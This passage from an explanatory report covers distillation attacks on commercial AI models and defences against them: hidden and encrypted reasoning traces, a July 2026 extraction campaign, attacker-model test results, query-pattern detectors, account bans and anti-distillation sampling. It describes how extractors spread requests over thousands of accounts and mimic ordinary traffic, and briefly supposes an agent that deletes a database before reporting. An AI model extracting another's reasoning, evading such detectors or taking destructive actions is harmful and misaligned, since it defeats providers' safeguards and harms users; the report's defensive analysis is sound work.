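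Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Fortune (2026) raised this when Anthropic made its first accusations. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge in that case had ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

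The charge of hypocrisy is fair when applied to training. A company that defends training a model on authors' books without their consent cannot easily object in principle when a competitor trains one on its model's answers. It has a better case against using stolen cards, giving false identities and breaking contracts, which would be wrong whatever the accounts were used for.

### How much of the gap distillation explains

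An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that distilled copies lack the original models' full capabilities but sell for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who trained a model on o1's answers warned that developers who depend on distillation may have to wait for others to make breakthroughs.

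Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the computation needed several-fold, which is more consistent with it being an important factor in Chinese models' progress than with it explaining most of that progress. A saving of that size would narrow a tenfold gap in computing power, but Chinese developers would still have to close a good part of the gap in other ways. Nobody can observe how good Kimi or Qwen would have been without training on answers from American models. But if Washington is right, Chinese models should fall further behind as American companies reveal less of how their models reach an answer.

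## Hiding the model's reasoning from its users

A service can return a model's full intermediate text (its reasoning trace), a summary of it, or nothing. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the full traces of their closed models. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have had to fix how they hide these traces.

### Full traces, summaries and bare answers

In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a customer asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, which is the largest whole number that divides both. The answer is 21, and the reasoning returned with it consists of three divisions:

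1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Someone who sees only the answer can easily confirm that 21 divides both numbers, but not that it is the largest number that does. If the divisions are also shown, the reader can check each one and, if the answer is wrong, find the mistake.

The divisions are also useful to a copier, because they show a method that works for any two numbers. Given a prompt x, a trace r and an answer y, a copier who has the trace can train a surrogate to minimise

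−log q(r | x) − log q(y | x, r),

where q is the probability the surrogate assigns. The first term rewards the surrogate for reproducing the reasoning, and the second for giving the same answer after it. Without the trace, the copier has only −log q(y | x), and the surrogate has to find its own way from the question to the answer. The trace also provides more text. If it is 5,000 tokens long and the answer 500, a copier who gets both has 11 times as much to train on. Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for copying, as quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

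Customers value traces too, particularly when a model works as an agent on long tasks by itself. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the tokens in a trace and need them to work out what an agent did. A trace isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. This matters more for an agent that could delete a database before it reports anything than for a single question, where the user can judge the answer.

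OpenAI provides full traces with gpt-oss, its open-weight models, for analysis and safety research. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells developers not to show these traces to end users, because they may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's instructions to the model. Those are good reasons to hide a trace from the public, but not from the developer who wrote the instructions.

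Showing users a summary of the model's reasoning is a compromise between showing all of it and hiding it. At Anthropic, a second model writes the summary and keeps the main ideas. The customer can usually tell which approach Claude took, but the summary may leave out the step that went wrong. Someone trying to copy the model also learns the approach, but doesn't see the exact text of the reasoning.

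Returning none of the reasoning reveals the least to anyone trying to copy the model. The customer also gets the answer sooner, because the service doesn't have to send the reasoning first. But the customer still pays for the full trace and can't count the tokens in it. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, 5,000 hidden tokens cost 20 cents.

### What the three companies return

OpenAI's models return summaries of their reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, an OpenAI document from the time of the o3 and o4-mini models, attributes this to safety. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* still listed reasoning summaries as content that users normally see.

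Anthropic offers no setting that returns the full trace. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models return a summary by default, with the first few lines in more detail to help developers improve their prompts. Newer models return an empty field unless the customer asks for a summary. A setting still in beta hides the reasoning but returns short notes between an agent's actions about what the model has just found and what it will do next. This partly answers O'Shei's objection. However, the model can skip these notes, and it writes fewer of them in long chains of actions, where a customer would need them most.

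Google offers optional summaries of the model's reasoning, and a code sample in its *Gemini が考えています* turns them on. It also returns thought signatures, which Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes as encrypted representations of the model's internal thought process. The customer can't read these signatures but has to send them back with later requests. Gemini 3 models enforce this more strictly than earlier ones, even when the customer sets reasoning to the minimum.

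### Why customers carry text they cannot read

*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, but also send an encrypted copy of the actual reasoning through the API. The companies send this copy because the model may need its earlier reasoning again, and some services do not store conversations.

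Suppose a customer asks about the weather in Paris. The model decides to consult a weather service, which runs on the customer's side, so it has to stop and wait. The exchange then goes like this:

1. The owner's service encrypts the reasoning so far with a secret key and sends the encrypted block to the customer, along with the request for the weather.
2. The customer's program looks up the weather.
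3. The program sends back the whole conversation, the unread block and the result, "20°C, sunny".
4. The service decrypts the block and puts the reasoning back in front of the model, which continues from where it stopped.

Without the block, the model would have to continue without the reasoning that led it to request the weather. That loss hardly matters in this example, but an agent repairing a large program could lose the results of an hour spent ruling out possible causes. The arrangement also suits customers who don't want the service to keep their data.

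### What encryption guarantees

Encryption keeps the customer from reading the block without the service's key. It doesn't hide the approximate length of the reasoning, which the customer can also estimate from the bill. To prevent forgery, the service attaches an authentication code that only someone with the key can compute. If the customer changes even one character of the block, the code no longer matches. Anthropic uses such a check to verify that Claude wrote the reasoning a customer sends back.

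Neither of these limits where a genuine block can be used. A train ticket can be impossible to forge and still be valid for anyone who picks it up, unless it carries a name and a date. A service can add the equivalent of these to a block by computing the code from more than the encrypted text. In simplified form,

c = E(k, r) and t = M(k, c, a, h, m).

Here r is the reasoning, k the secret key and c the encrypted text. The code t depends on c, the account a, a fingerprint h of the conversation so far, and the model m. When a block comes back, the service recomputes t using the new request's account, conversation and model. If any of these has changed, the codes differ and the service can refuse the block.

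A block of encrypted reasoning can be tied to an account, a conversation and a model. Tying it to the account that produced it protects privacy, because people share transcripts and transcripts leak. The reasoning in them is encrypted, so nobody may notice that it contains private information. Tying a block to its conversation ensures that the model sees its reasoning only after the messages and instructions that led to it. Tying it to a model matters because models differ in how well they resist attempts to extract reasoning. If several models accept the same block, an attacker can use the least protected one.

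In mid-2026, researchers and outside operators recovered hidden reasoning from commercial models without breaking the encryption.

### The campaign of July 2026

The campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September began on 1 July with a small number of requests. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that on 24 and 25 July, OpenAI observed 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users, or fewer than four requests per user. OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and said it had stopped the campaign completely by 28 July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators did not get into a database or users' stored conversations.

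It is unclear how much the operators obtained. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and did not publish a success rate or name the models. If all 16,000 requests had produced traces of 10,000 tokens each, the total would be 160 million tokens. That is 4% of what Epoch AI estimates it takes to distil a model like DeepSeek-R1, although the researchers in Shanghai trained their model on only about 5,000 selected answers from o1. The 16,000 requests cover only two days.

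OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. It did not say how many users belonged to this cluster, and it was unsure whether one group was behind everything it had seen. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution, and declined "for security reasons" when asked for more. OpenAI may well have convincing account records, but outsiders can't judge them.

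The dates also make it hard to connect the campaign with Kimi K3. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to train K3, but says the model was released on 16 July, more than a week before the peak. Traces from the peak could have been used to train a later model, but not K3 as first released. Asked about this in July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not yet say either way.

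Anthropic's separate accusations lend OpenAI's account some support. In a September report, Anthropic accused Moonshot of recovering Claude's hidden reasoning and relaying customers' requests to the model, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, according to Tom's Hardware. Two companies with separate records therefore suspect Moonshot of the same practice, although both compete with it.

### Tighter binding and limits on edited history

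OpenAI first closed a route that let someone with another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents. It also strengthened the separation between users, organisations and families of models, and added checks on streamed replies that might expose reasoning. In November, with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI began tying the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If anyone rewrites an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the reasoning, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, which adds that OpenAI is also applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra.

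Anthropic calls its version preserved thinking. Its developer page, *Preserved thinking*, sets out the three things that a block depends on, and a help-centre article with the same title gives the dates and reasons. The main rules are as follows.

| What the service checks | Where the check applies | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages, instructions and tools | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for all accounts; Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 for accounts created since 31 August 2026 | The request fails, unless the customer has chosen to have the block dropped |
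| Account | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | The service drops the block and answers without it |
| Model | Each model reads blocks only from certain others | The service drops the block and answers without it |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. The rules about models mostly let reasoning pass to more capable models but not back. For instance, Fable 5.1 can read reasoning blocks from Opus 5.5, but not the reverse. A customer who switches from Fable to Opus mid-task therefore loses Fable's earlier reasoning until they switch back.

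These restrictions also affect developers who have no interest in copying Claude. Many agents shorten their history, add reminders or change tools as they go, and a request can fail if the agent does any of these by editing what it sent before. A developer who removes a password from the history must also remove every block of reasoning after the password first appeared. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can considerably increase the number of output tokens, which the customer pays for. It now offers ways to shorten a conversation or change tools without invalidating the reasoning. Leaving the history unchanged also lets the service reuse more of its prompt cache, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

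Customers could not read the closed models' full reasoning traces even before the repairs, so the repairs did not take that access away. O'Shei's objection is really to the earlier decision to hide the reasoning and to Anthropic's newer default of returning no summary.

### The measured effects

The only evidence from outside the companies comes from the independent researchers, who tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. According to Tom's Hardware, they could no longer carry out the same attacks after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report, though this doesn't rule out new attacks.

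Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence from the company's own service that copiers were harvesting 90 to 99% less data. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens they extracted. It covers all of Anthropic's new measures together, including classifiers and account bans, so it doesn't show how much the binding of blocks contributed.

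KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* cautions that nobody has independently audited the claimed 90 to 99% reduction, and that copiers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so the real reduction would be smaller if some copiers found a method it doesn't recognise. Even within the claimed range, a 90% reduction would leave copiers with ten times as much extracted material as a 99% reduction.

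OpenAI's figures, published on 20 November, are averages from a laboratory test. Six attacker models tried to extract reasoning automatically, adapting their attempts to the replies they got.

| Reasoning the attackers wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% succeeded | 0.2% succeeded |
| From the current request | 22.9% succeeded | 0.9% succeeded |

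The first row shows a 270-fold improvement and the second about a 25-fold one. This difference is plausible because binding a block to its conversation protects reasoning from earlier requests, while for the current request OpenAI has to rely on the model's refusals and on filters. If each of 16,000 requests like those in July counted as one attempt, attackers seeking earlier reasoning would have succeeded about 8,600 times under the old safeguards and 32 times under the new ones, and those seeking current reasoning about 3,700 and 144 times.

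OpenAI knew the hidden reasoning, so it could check whether an attack in the test had recovered it. But the test compares a new model with new safeguards to an old model with old ones, so the separate effects of the model and the safeguards are unclear. The attackers were also OpenAI's own, and people with months to work and a commercial reason to succeed might do better. OpenAI's percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's, because OpenAI measured how often test attacks succeeded and Anthropic measured how much real copiers took.

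### How much the exact trace helps a student model

OpenAI also tested whether hiding a model's exact reasoning makes a difference to a copier who can still see everything else. It trained two copies of the same pretrained model, the students, on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see. The other learned from the teacher's exact traces, including the reasoning. OpenAI wanted to know how much of the teacher's cybersecurity skill, which is also useful for attacks, each student would pick up.

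After supervised fine-tuning, the student with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI then gave both students some reinforcement learning. After that, the student with exact traces stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested for its answers, and the other student did better with less, OKDIARIO reports. O’Shei omits this dependence on computation and reports that the student with exact traces outperformed the other after both stages.

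This may be because a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length, which helps when there is room for it but otherwise wastes effort. The second student may also have learned through practice much of what the first learned by imitation. If so, hiding the trace will protect owners less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning for training.

OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of skills useful for cyberattacks. The experiment supports that cautious conclusion, at least for copiers who do little further training or can use a lot of computation for each answer. Both students learned from at least a summary of the teacher's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what owners gain by also withholding summaries, as Anthropic's newer models do by default.

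## Detecting extraction from patterns of use

The owner has to reply to queries, so an extractor can collect many replies even if each one reveals little. Checking queries one at a time fails when the extractor sends the same kinds of input as other users. Checking many queries together works better because small differences add up.

Suppose 1% of ordinary prompts ask for a fully reasoned data analysis, compared with 3% of an extractor's. A single such prompt is very weak evidence of extraction. But 1,000 ordinary prompts would include about 10 of these requests, give or take 3, while 1,000 from an extractor would include about 30, a count that ordinary use would hardly ever produce. If the extractor's prompts have exactly the same mix as everyone else's, the owner can't detect the extractor from their content, however many there are, and has to look at something else.

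In February 2026, Anthropic published a prompt similar to ones it had seen in the alleged campaigns against Claude. The prompt told the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, which any business customer might request. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

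A service can also record when requests arrive, where they come from and who pays for them. Anthropic noticed that the accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns with coordinated timing. These signs are more convincing in combination, since each can have an innocent explanation. For example, one company may pay for several accounts, and scheduled jobs often start on the hour.

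### Estimating what a customer already knows

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor that estimates how much of a decision tree each customer could have copied so far. The host runs the monitor and warns the owner when the estimate passes a threshold.

In one version, the monitor trains its own tree on the customer's queries and replies, as an extractor would. It then tests how well this tree separates the classes in a validation set S that the owner supplies. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how mixed a set is, where pᵢ is the share of records in class i. The tree's information gain is the reduction in entropy after sorting:

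gain = H(S) − Σₗ (|Sₗ|/|S|) × H(Sₗ),

where Sₗ is the part of S that reaches leaf l. The extraction status is this gain divided by the gain of the owner's tree. Take 100 records split evenly between two classes, which have an entropy of 1 (using logarithms to base 2). If the customer's tree sorts them into two groups of 50 that are each 90% one class, the remaining entropy is 0.47 and the gain is 0.53. If the owner's tree has a gain of 0.90, the customer's status is 59%.

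Storing every query and retraining trees takes a lot of storage and computation, so the other version keeps only a summary. For each leaf the customer's queries have reached, it records the lowest and highest value of every field in those queries. These limits form a box that lies entirely within the leaf. The monitor then calculates what fraction of each class's volume the boxes cover. The customer's status is the average of these fractions, weighted by each class's share of the training records. Suppose a customer's boxes cover 25% of the "refuse" region of a loan model and 40% of the "approve" region. If 30% of the training records were refusals, the status is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 40% = 35.5%.

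Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor on four trees at BigML, using random queries and Tramèr and colleagues' tree-copying attack. The estimates roughly followed the accuracy of the copies. Early in the tree-copying attack, the first version overestimated this accuracy because the monitor's tree made better use of the queries than the attacker did.

The monitor can also look for groups of customers who are pooling their replies. Among 100 customers there are about 75 million possible groups of five, so Kesarwani and colleagues start with the customer who knows most and repeatedly add whoever contributes most to the total. This takes 490 checks but can miss the best group. In one test, ten users attacked the same tree, which predicted how happy people were from survey answers. After 1,000 queries each, the best-informed user had a status of 28%, the best group of three had 51%, and the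 best group of five had 69%.

Kesarwani and colleagues gave no false-alarm rate. One would be hard to define, because the monitor measures how much customers could know about the model, not whether they intend to copy it. A lender that scores 50,000 genuine applicants might cover most of a loan model without trying to copy it. The work was also limited to decision trees, and the box method requires numeric fields. A language model takes arbitrary text as input and has no equivalent of a leaf's volume.

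### PRADA and the distances between queries

PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks at how an account's queries are spaced and does not need to measure coverage of the model. For each new query, it finds the distance to the nearest earlier query that received the same label. It checks whether these distances follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

Images from honest users differ from one another in many small ways, so the distances between them tend to form a curve with a single peak. Many extraction attacks make new queries by shifting earlier ones by a fixed amount, as Papernot and colleagues did. The shifted images all lie at about the same distance from the originals, which adds a second peak.

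PRADA measures the fit with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

W = (Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²,

where the d's are the distances, d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest, d̄ is their average and the a's are fixed constants. W is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes, so PRADA raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold.

In tests on classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs, Juuti and colleagues detected every extraction attack known at the time, with no false alarms. They recognised that an attacker could restore the bell curve by sending extra, useless queries, but this would make the attack more expensive.

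PRADA did much worse on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* reports that the original method raised alarms for 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so an alarm gave no useful evidence of extraction. Distances between the embeddings of ordinary prompts apparently don't reliably follow a bell curve.

### Comparing a window of traffic with ordinary use

The June 2026 detector described in the same paper compares a window of 1,500 queries, from one account or many, with past queries that the owner believes are legitimate. It requires no assumption about the shape of normal traffic.

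The detector first turns each query into an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings lie close together. It then compares two sets of queries using the same kind of formula as Gao and colleagues' test for substituted models, except that the similarity of two embeddings x and y is

k(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²),

averaged over several values of σ, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

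To set the threshold, the detector compares 1,000 pairs of honest sets and takes the value that 95% of the results fall below. It then compares the new window with 20 honest sets and raises an alarm if the average result is above the threshold. It flagged only 0.3% of honest windows, rather than the expected 5% or so, probably because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

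The researchers tested it on 14 pairings of extraction queries with ordinary ones, based on four published attacks. They also adapted older methods to the same data, including PRADA and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query lies from the centre of normal traffic. The table gives the percentage of windows that set off an alarm.

| Extraction queries in the window | June 2026 detector | Mahalanobis distance | PRADA, adapted |
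|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

A service with 10 million requests a day would fill about 6,700 windows. A false-alarm rate of 0.3% would mean 20 false alarms a day. Someone would have to examine all 30,000 requests in those windows, because the detector doesn't identify which queries within a window are suspicious.

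The detector needs large windows to find extraction when extraction queries are a small share of the total. In a smaller test with five of the pairings, where 5% of the queries in a window were for extraction, it detected 74.4% of windows that held 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of those that held 100.

An extractor can try to choose queries that resemble ordinary traffic. In one test, this reduced detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. The researchers warn that a more determined attacker might do better, for example by paraphrasing queries from a larger pool.

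The method also depends on the reference data containing only honest queries. When the researchers replaced 1% of these with extraction queries, detection at the 5% level fell by about half. At 5% contamination, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows, because clean traffic now looked abnormal. An extractor who was active before the owner collected the reference data could cause this unintentionally. Ordinary use also changes over time, so the owner has to keep updating the reference data, and each update could introduce more contamination.

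These results probably overstate how well the detector would work on a large commercial service. The ordinary queries in each pairing came from a narrow source, such as film reviews or medical questions, while a general-purpose model receives a much wider range. The researchers also say their tests did not fully cover conversations with several turns, tool use or other languages.

### One campaign, thousands of accounts

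Most services limit how fast an account can send requests. This prevents one customer from overloading the service, but it does little against an extractor with many accounts, since N accounts with a daily limit of m can collect N × m replies a day. In the ten-day period that Anthropic described in September, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day. A limit low enough to stop this would make the service useless to ordinary customers.

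Spreading requests across accounts also weakens detectors that examine one account at a time. At six requests a day, an account would take more than eight months to fill a window of 1,500 requests. Combining all accounts fills the window at once, but mixes the extractor's requests with everyone else's. A service therefore needs to work out which accounts belong together before it analyses their requests. Payment details, internet addresses and timing can help it do this.

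Many resellers' networks also serve real customers. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans. They spread requests across Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms, so one company may not see the whole campaign.

### Identity checks, bans and charges

Owners can respond by making accounts harder to open and closing them sooner. If an account costs a to set up, yields r replies before the owner closes it, and each reply costs p, the extractor pays

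p + a/r

per reply. With a set-up cost of $5, an account that lasts for 700 replies adds 0.7 cents to each. If the owner closes it after 20 replies, it adds 25 cents. Identity checks raise a and quick bans lower r, so they work best together.

Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, in some cases less than two hours after an operation began. OpenAI strengthened its sign-up controls after the July campaign, according to The Tribune.

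OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace increased considerably over the summer of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. OKDIARIO reports that once OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts. These totals reflect OpenAI's effort but don't measure how much copying it prevents, because one operator can open thousands of accounts and replace them.

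*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, explains that a copy's ability depends partly on how many replies the copier can collect. An owner who blocks only some of these replies may therefore still face a weaker competitor.

Anthropic and OpenAI also share technical signs of extraction with other AI developers, and both have passed information to government bodies. This should make it harder for a network to move to another provider when one closes its accounts. Cloud platforms have to cooperate too, because a model's owner may be unable to see the prompts sent through them, as on Amazon's Bedrock. After the July campaign, OpenAI worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts that used their services, and said it still had to ensure that models hosted by partners had the same protections as its own.

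Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block before the model replies. If each attempt costs c and a share s succeeds, an extractor who pays for every attempt spends c/s per success, compared with c for one who pays only for successful attempts. At a success rate of 1%, paying for every attempt costs 100 times as much. The charge has less effect on someone using a stolen card, and an honest customer whose request is blocked by mistake pays without getting a reply.

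Owners lose money from these measures as well. Anthropic said it had turned away revenue from trillions of tokens of traffic.

### Anthropic's classifier and the arithmetic of false alarms

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to screen requests for direct and indirect attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's account in The Straits Times, the classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1% and is about as robust as the filters that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons. In October it covered Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. An extractor who trains only on ordinary answers might not trigger it.

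Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of using two stages in a filter that blocks harmful content rather than extraction. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The first can raise many false alarms because it does not refuse anything itself. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest requests, and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.05%. But both stages must flag extraction for it to be detected, so if each catches 95% of what reaches it, the combined detection rate is only about 90%.

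A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds very low, but, as with membership inference, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the real cases are. Take a service that receives 10 million requests a day, with a filter that catches 90% of extraction requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| Extraction requests | Correct flags per day | False flags per day | Share of flags that are correct |
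|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of traffic, or 50,000 | 45,000 | 9,950 | 82% |
| 0.01% of traffic, or 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |

A filter flags almost the same number of honest requests whether extractors are common or rare. As it drives extractors away, an owner may therefore find that its flags are correct less often, even though the filter has not changed.

The harm from a false flag also depends on how the provider responds. Blocking one request is usually a minor inconvenience, whereas closing an account can stop a company's product from working. If one in 1,000 honest requests were flagged at random, a customer who sent 1,000 a day would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag on any given day. If the provider acted only after five flags in a day, the customer's daily chance of facing action would be about 0.4%. Real errors are less random, because a customer whose work resembles extraction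 will keep sending the kinds of request that get flagged.

### Researchers, small firms and privacy

Legitimate testing can look like extraction. Someone testing a model for bias may send thousands of versions of the same question, and customers checking whether the provider has swapped the model need to send the same prompts repeatedly. An owner can exempt researchers it has approved, but then it decides who may study its model, and researchers who want to keep their tests private from the owner can't do so.

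Small firms may have trouble for similar reasons. In *Account Banned for "Distillation"*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Yobelock describes losing an account after using OpenAI's own evaluation tool to run more than 100 automated tests on prompts for marketing copy. Yobelock writes that support staff ignored requests for help or said that the e-mail address did not exist, although OpenAI had sent the ban notice to it.

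Another customer, in *False "Distillation" claim on account with no response*, says that OpenAI closed a company account used for database reports and image analysis. A week earlier, the customer's company had noticed $100 of unexpected use and replaced its API key. When the customer opened a second account, OpenAI banned it too, for "recidivism".

Both posts give only the customers' side, and their explanations are guesses. The second explanation is plausible because resellers use stolen keys, so extraction traffic can come from an honest company's account. Providers need rules against banned customers returning to counter hydra clusters, but these rules also punish a customer who opens a new account after a mistaken ban. OpenAI has not published an error rate for its account actions. If 1% of 10,000 actions in a week were mistaken, 100 customers would lose access, and a fast, competent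 appeals process would matter more to them than a slightly better filter.

Linking accounts also requires the owner to collect and compare information about every user, though the great majority are not copying anything. The request details that Anthropic used to trace accounts to DeepSeek's researchers could also identify a journalist or another company's employees. Some detectors need less information. Kesarwani and colleagues' box method, for instance, can discard the queries and keep only the limits of each box, although they designed it to save computing power.

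Sharing signals between companies makes mistakes more harmful. If one provider wrongly links an internet address or payment detail to extraction, the person using it could also have trouble at another provider, which may know nothing about the original evidence. Providers could reduce this risk by giving each shared signal an expiry date and using it only as a reason to investigate.

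## Altering answers and marking them for later proof

An owner who can't keep copiers out can still alter the answers they collect. Some methods make a surrogate trained on those answers perform worse. Others add a provenance signal, a statistical mark that the owner hopes to detect later in the surrogate. Honest customers usually receive the altered text too, so the changes must leave it useful to them.

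### Falsified confidence scores

Researchers first tried altering answers on classifiers. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, who had copied image classifiers with Knockoff Nets, proposed a defence in *Prediction Poisoning* (2020) that replaces the true scores with false ones chosen to disrupt the training of a copy. This goes further than rounding the scores.

A copier's training program uses the returned scores to decide in which direction to move the surrogate's parameters. For scores y₁, …, y_K, that direction is

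u(y) = Σₖ yₖ ∇log qₖ(x),

where qₖ(x) is the probability the surrogate gives to label k. The service doesn't have the surrogate, so it computes the gradients on a model of its own. It then looks for false scores ỹ that

maximise ‖ u(ỹ)/‖u(ỹ)‖ − u(y)/‖u(y)‖ ‖², subject to ‖ỹ − y‖ ≤ ε.

Dividing by the lengths means only the angle between the two directions matters. The false scores must be valid probabilities, and ε limits how far they can differ from the true scores. Suppose the true scores are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the service measures distortion by adding up the absolute changes. With ε = 0.5, it could return 0.45, 0.20 and 0.35. The top label stays the same, but a customer who uses its probability to weigh costs would work with 45% instead of 70%.

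Accuracy figures don't measure this harm. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) tested the defence on an image classifier with 91.56% accuracy. One setting left the accuracy unchanged, and a stronger one lowered it to 89.45%. The paper's own attack uses only labels, so false scores don't affect it when the top label is still correct.

### Antidistillation sampling

Language-model services mostly return text, so later methods alter the wording instead. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how a model picks each token. The method uses a small proxy model in place of the unknown surrogate to estimate how much training on each candidate token would harm the surrogate's performance, and makes the harmful tokens more likely to be picked.

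The owner first computes the direction g in which a change to the proxy's parameters θ raises its error on some task fastest. The owner then saves a second, slightly worse proxy with parameters θ + εg. The harm score of a token t is

Δ(t) = [log q(t; θ + εg) − log q(t; θ)] / ε,

where q is the proxy's probability. A positive score means that the worse proxy finds t more likely than the ordinary one does, so training on t would push the ordinary proxy towards the worse one. The service draws each token with a probability proportional to

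exp(log p(t)/T + λΔ(t)),

where p is the original model's probability, T the temperature and λ the strength of the defence. Suppose the original gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "wait" 0.4, and their harm scores are −1 and 2. At T = 1 and λ = 0.3, the probabilities become 0.38 and 0.62.

Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as the original and a 3-billion-parameter surrogate. They could push the surrogate's accuracy below its level before any copying while the original still got 70% of its answers right. Raising the temperature, a cruder way to spoil the text, did this only once the original's score had fallen to 20%. Even 70% is a large drop, however. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *The Distillation Game* that the same original scores about 87% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with its text unaltered.

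The reasoning suffers more than the final answers. Allouah and colleagues show one trace that starts sensibly and then keeps repeating the word "raiding". *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switched to another language after an English question, and others that reached the right answer through degraded reasoning. A customer who checks the steps would notice this damage, even though a test that marks only final answers does not measure it.

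### Retraining the last layer and rewriting the reasoning

In *DOGe*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) retrained only the original model's last layer. The training rewards correct answers, and for the tokens before the answer it also rewards predictions that differ from a proxy model's. Generating a reply takes no more computation than before. The altered model usually still reasons coherently, but it adds expressions of doubt and needless checks. In one failure, it mixed languages and inserted stray words but reached the right answer.

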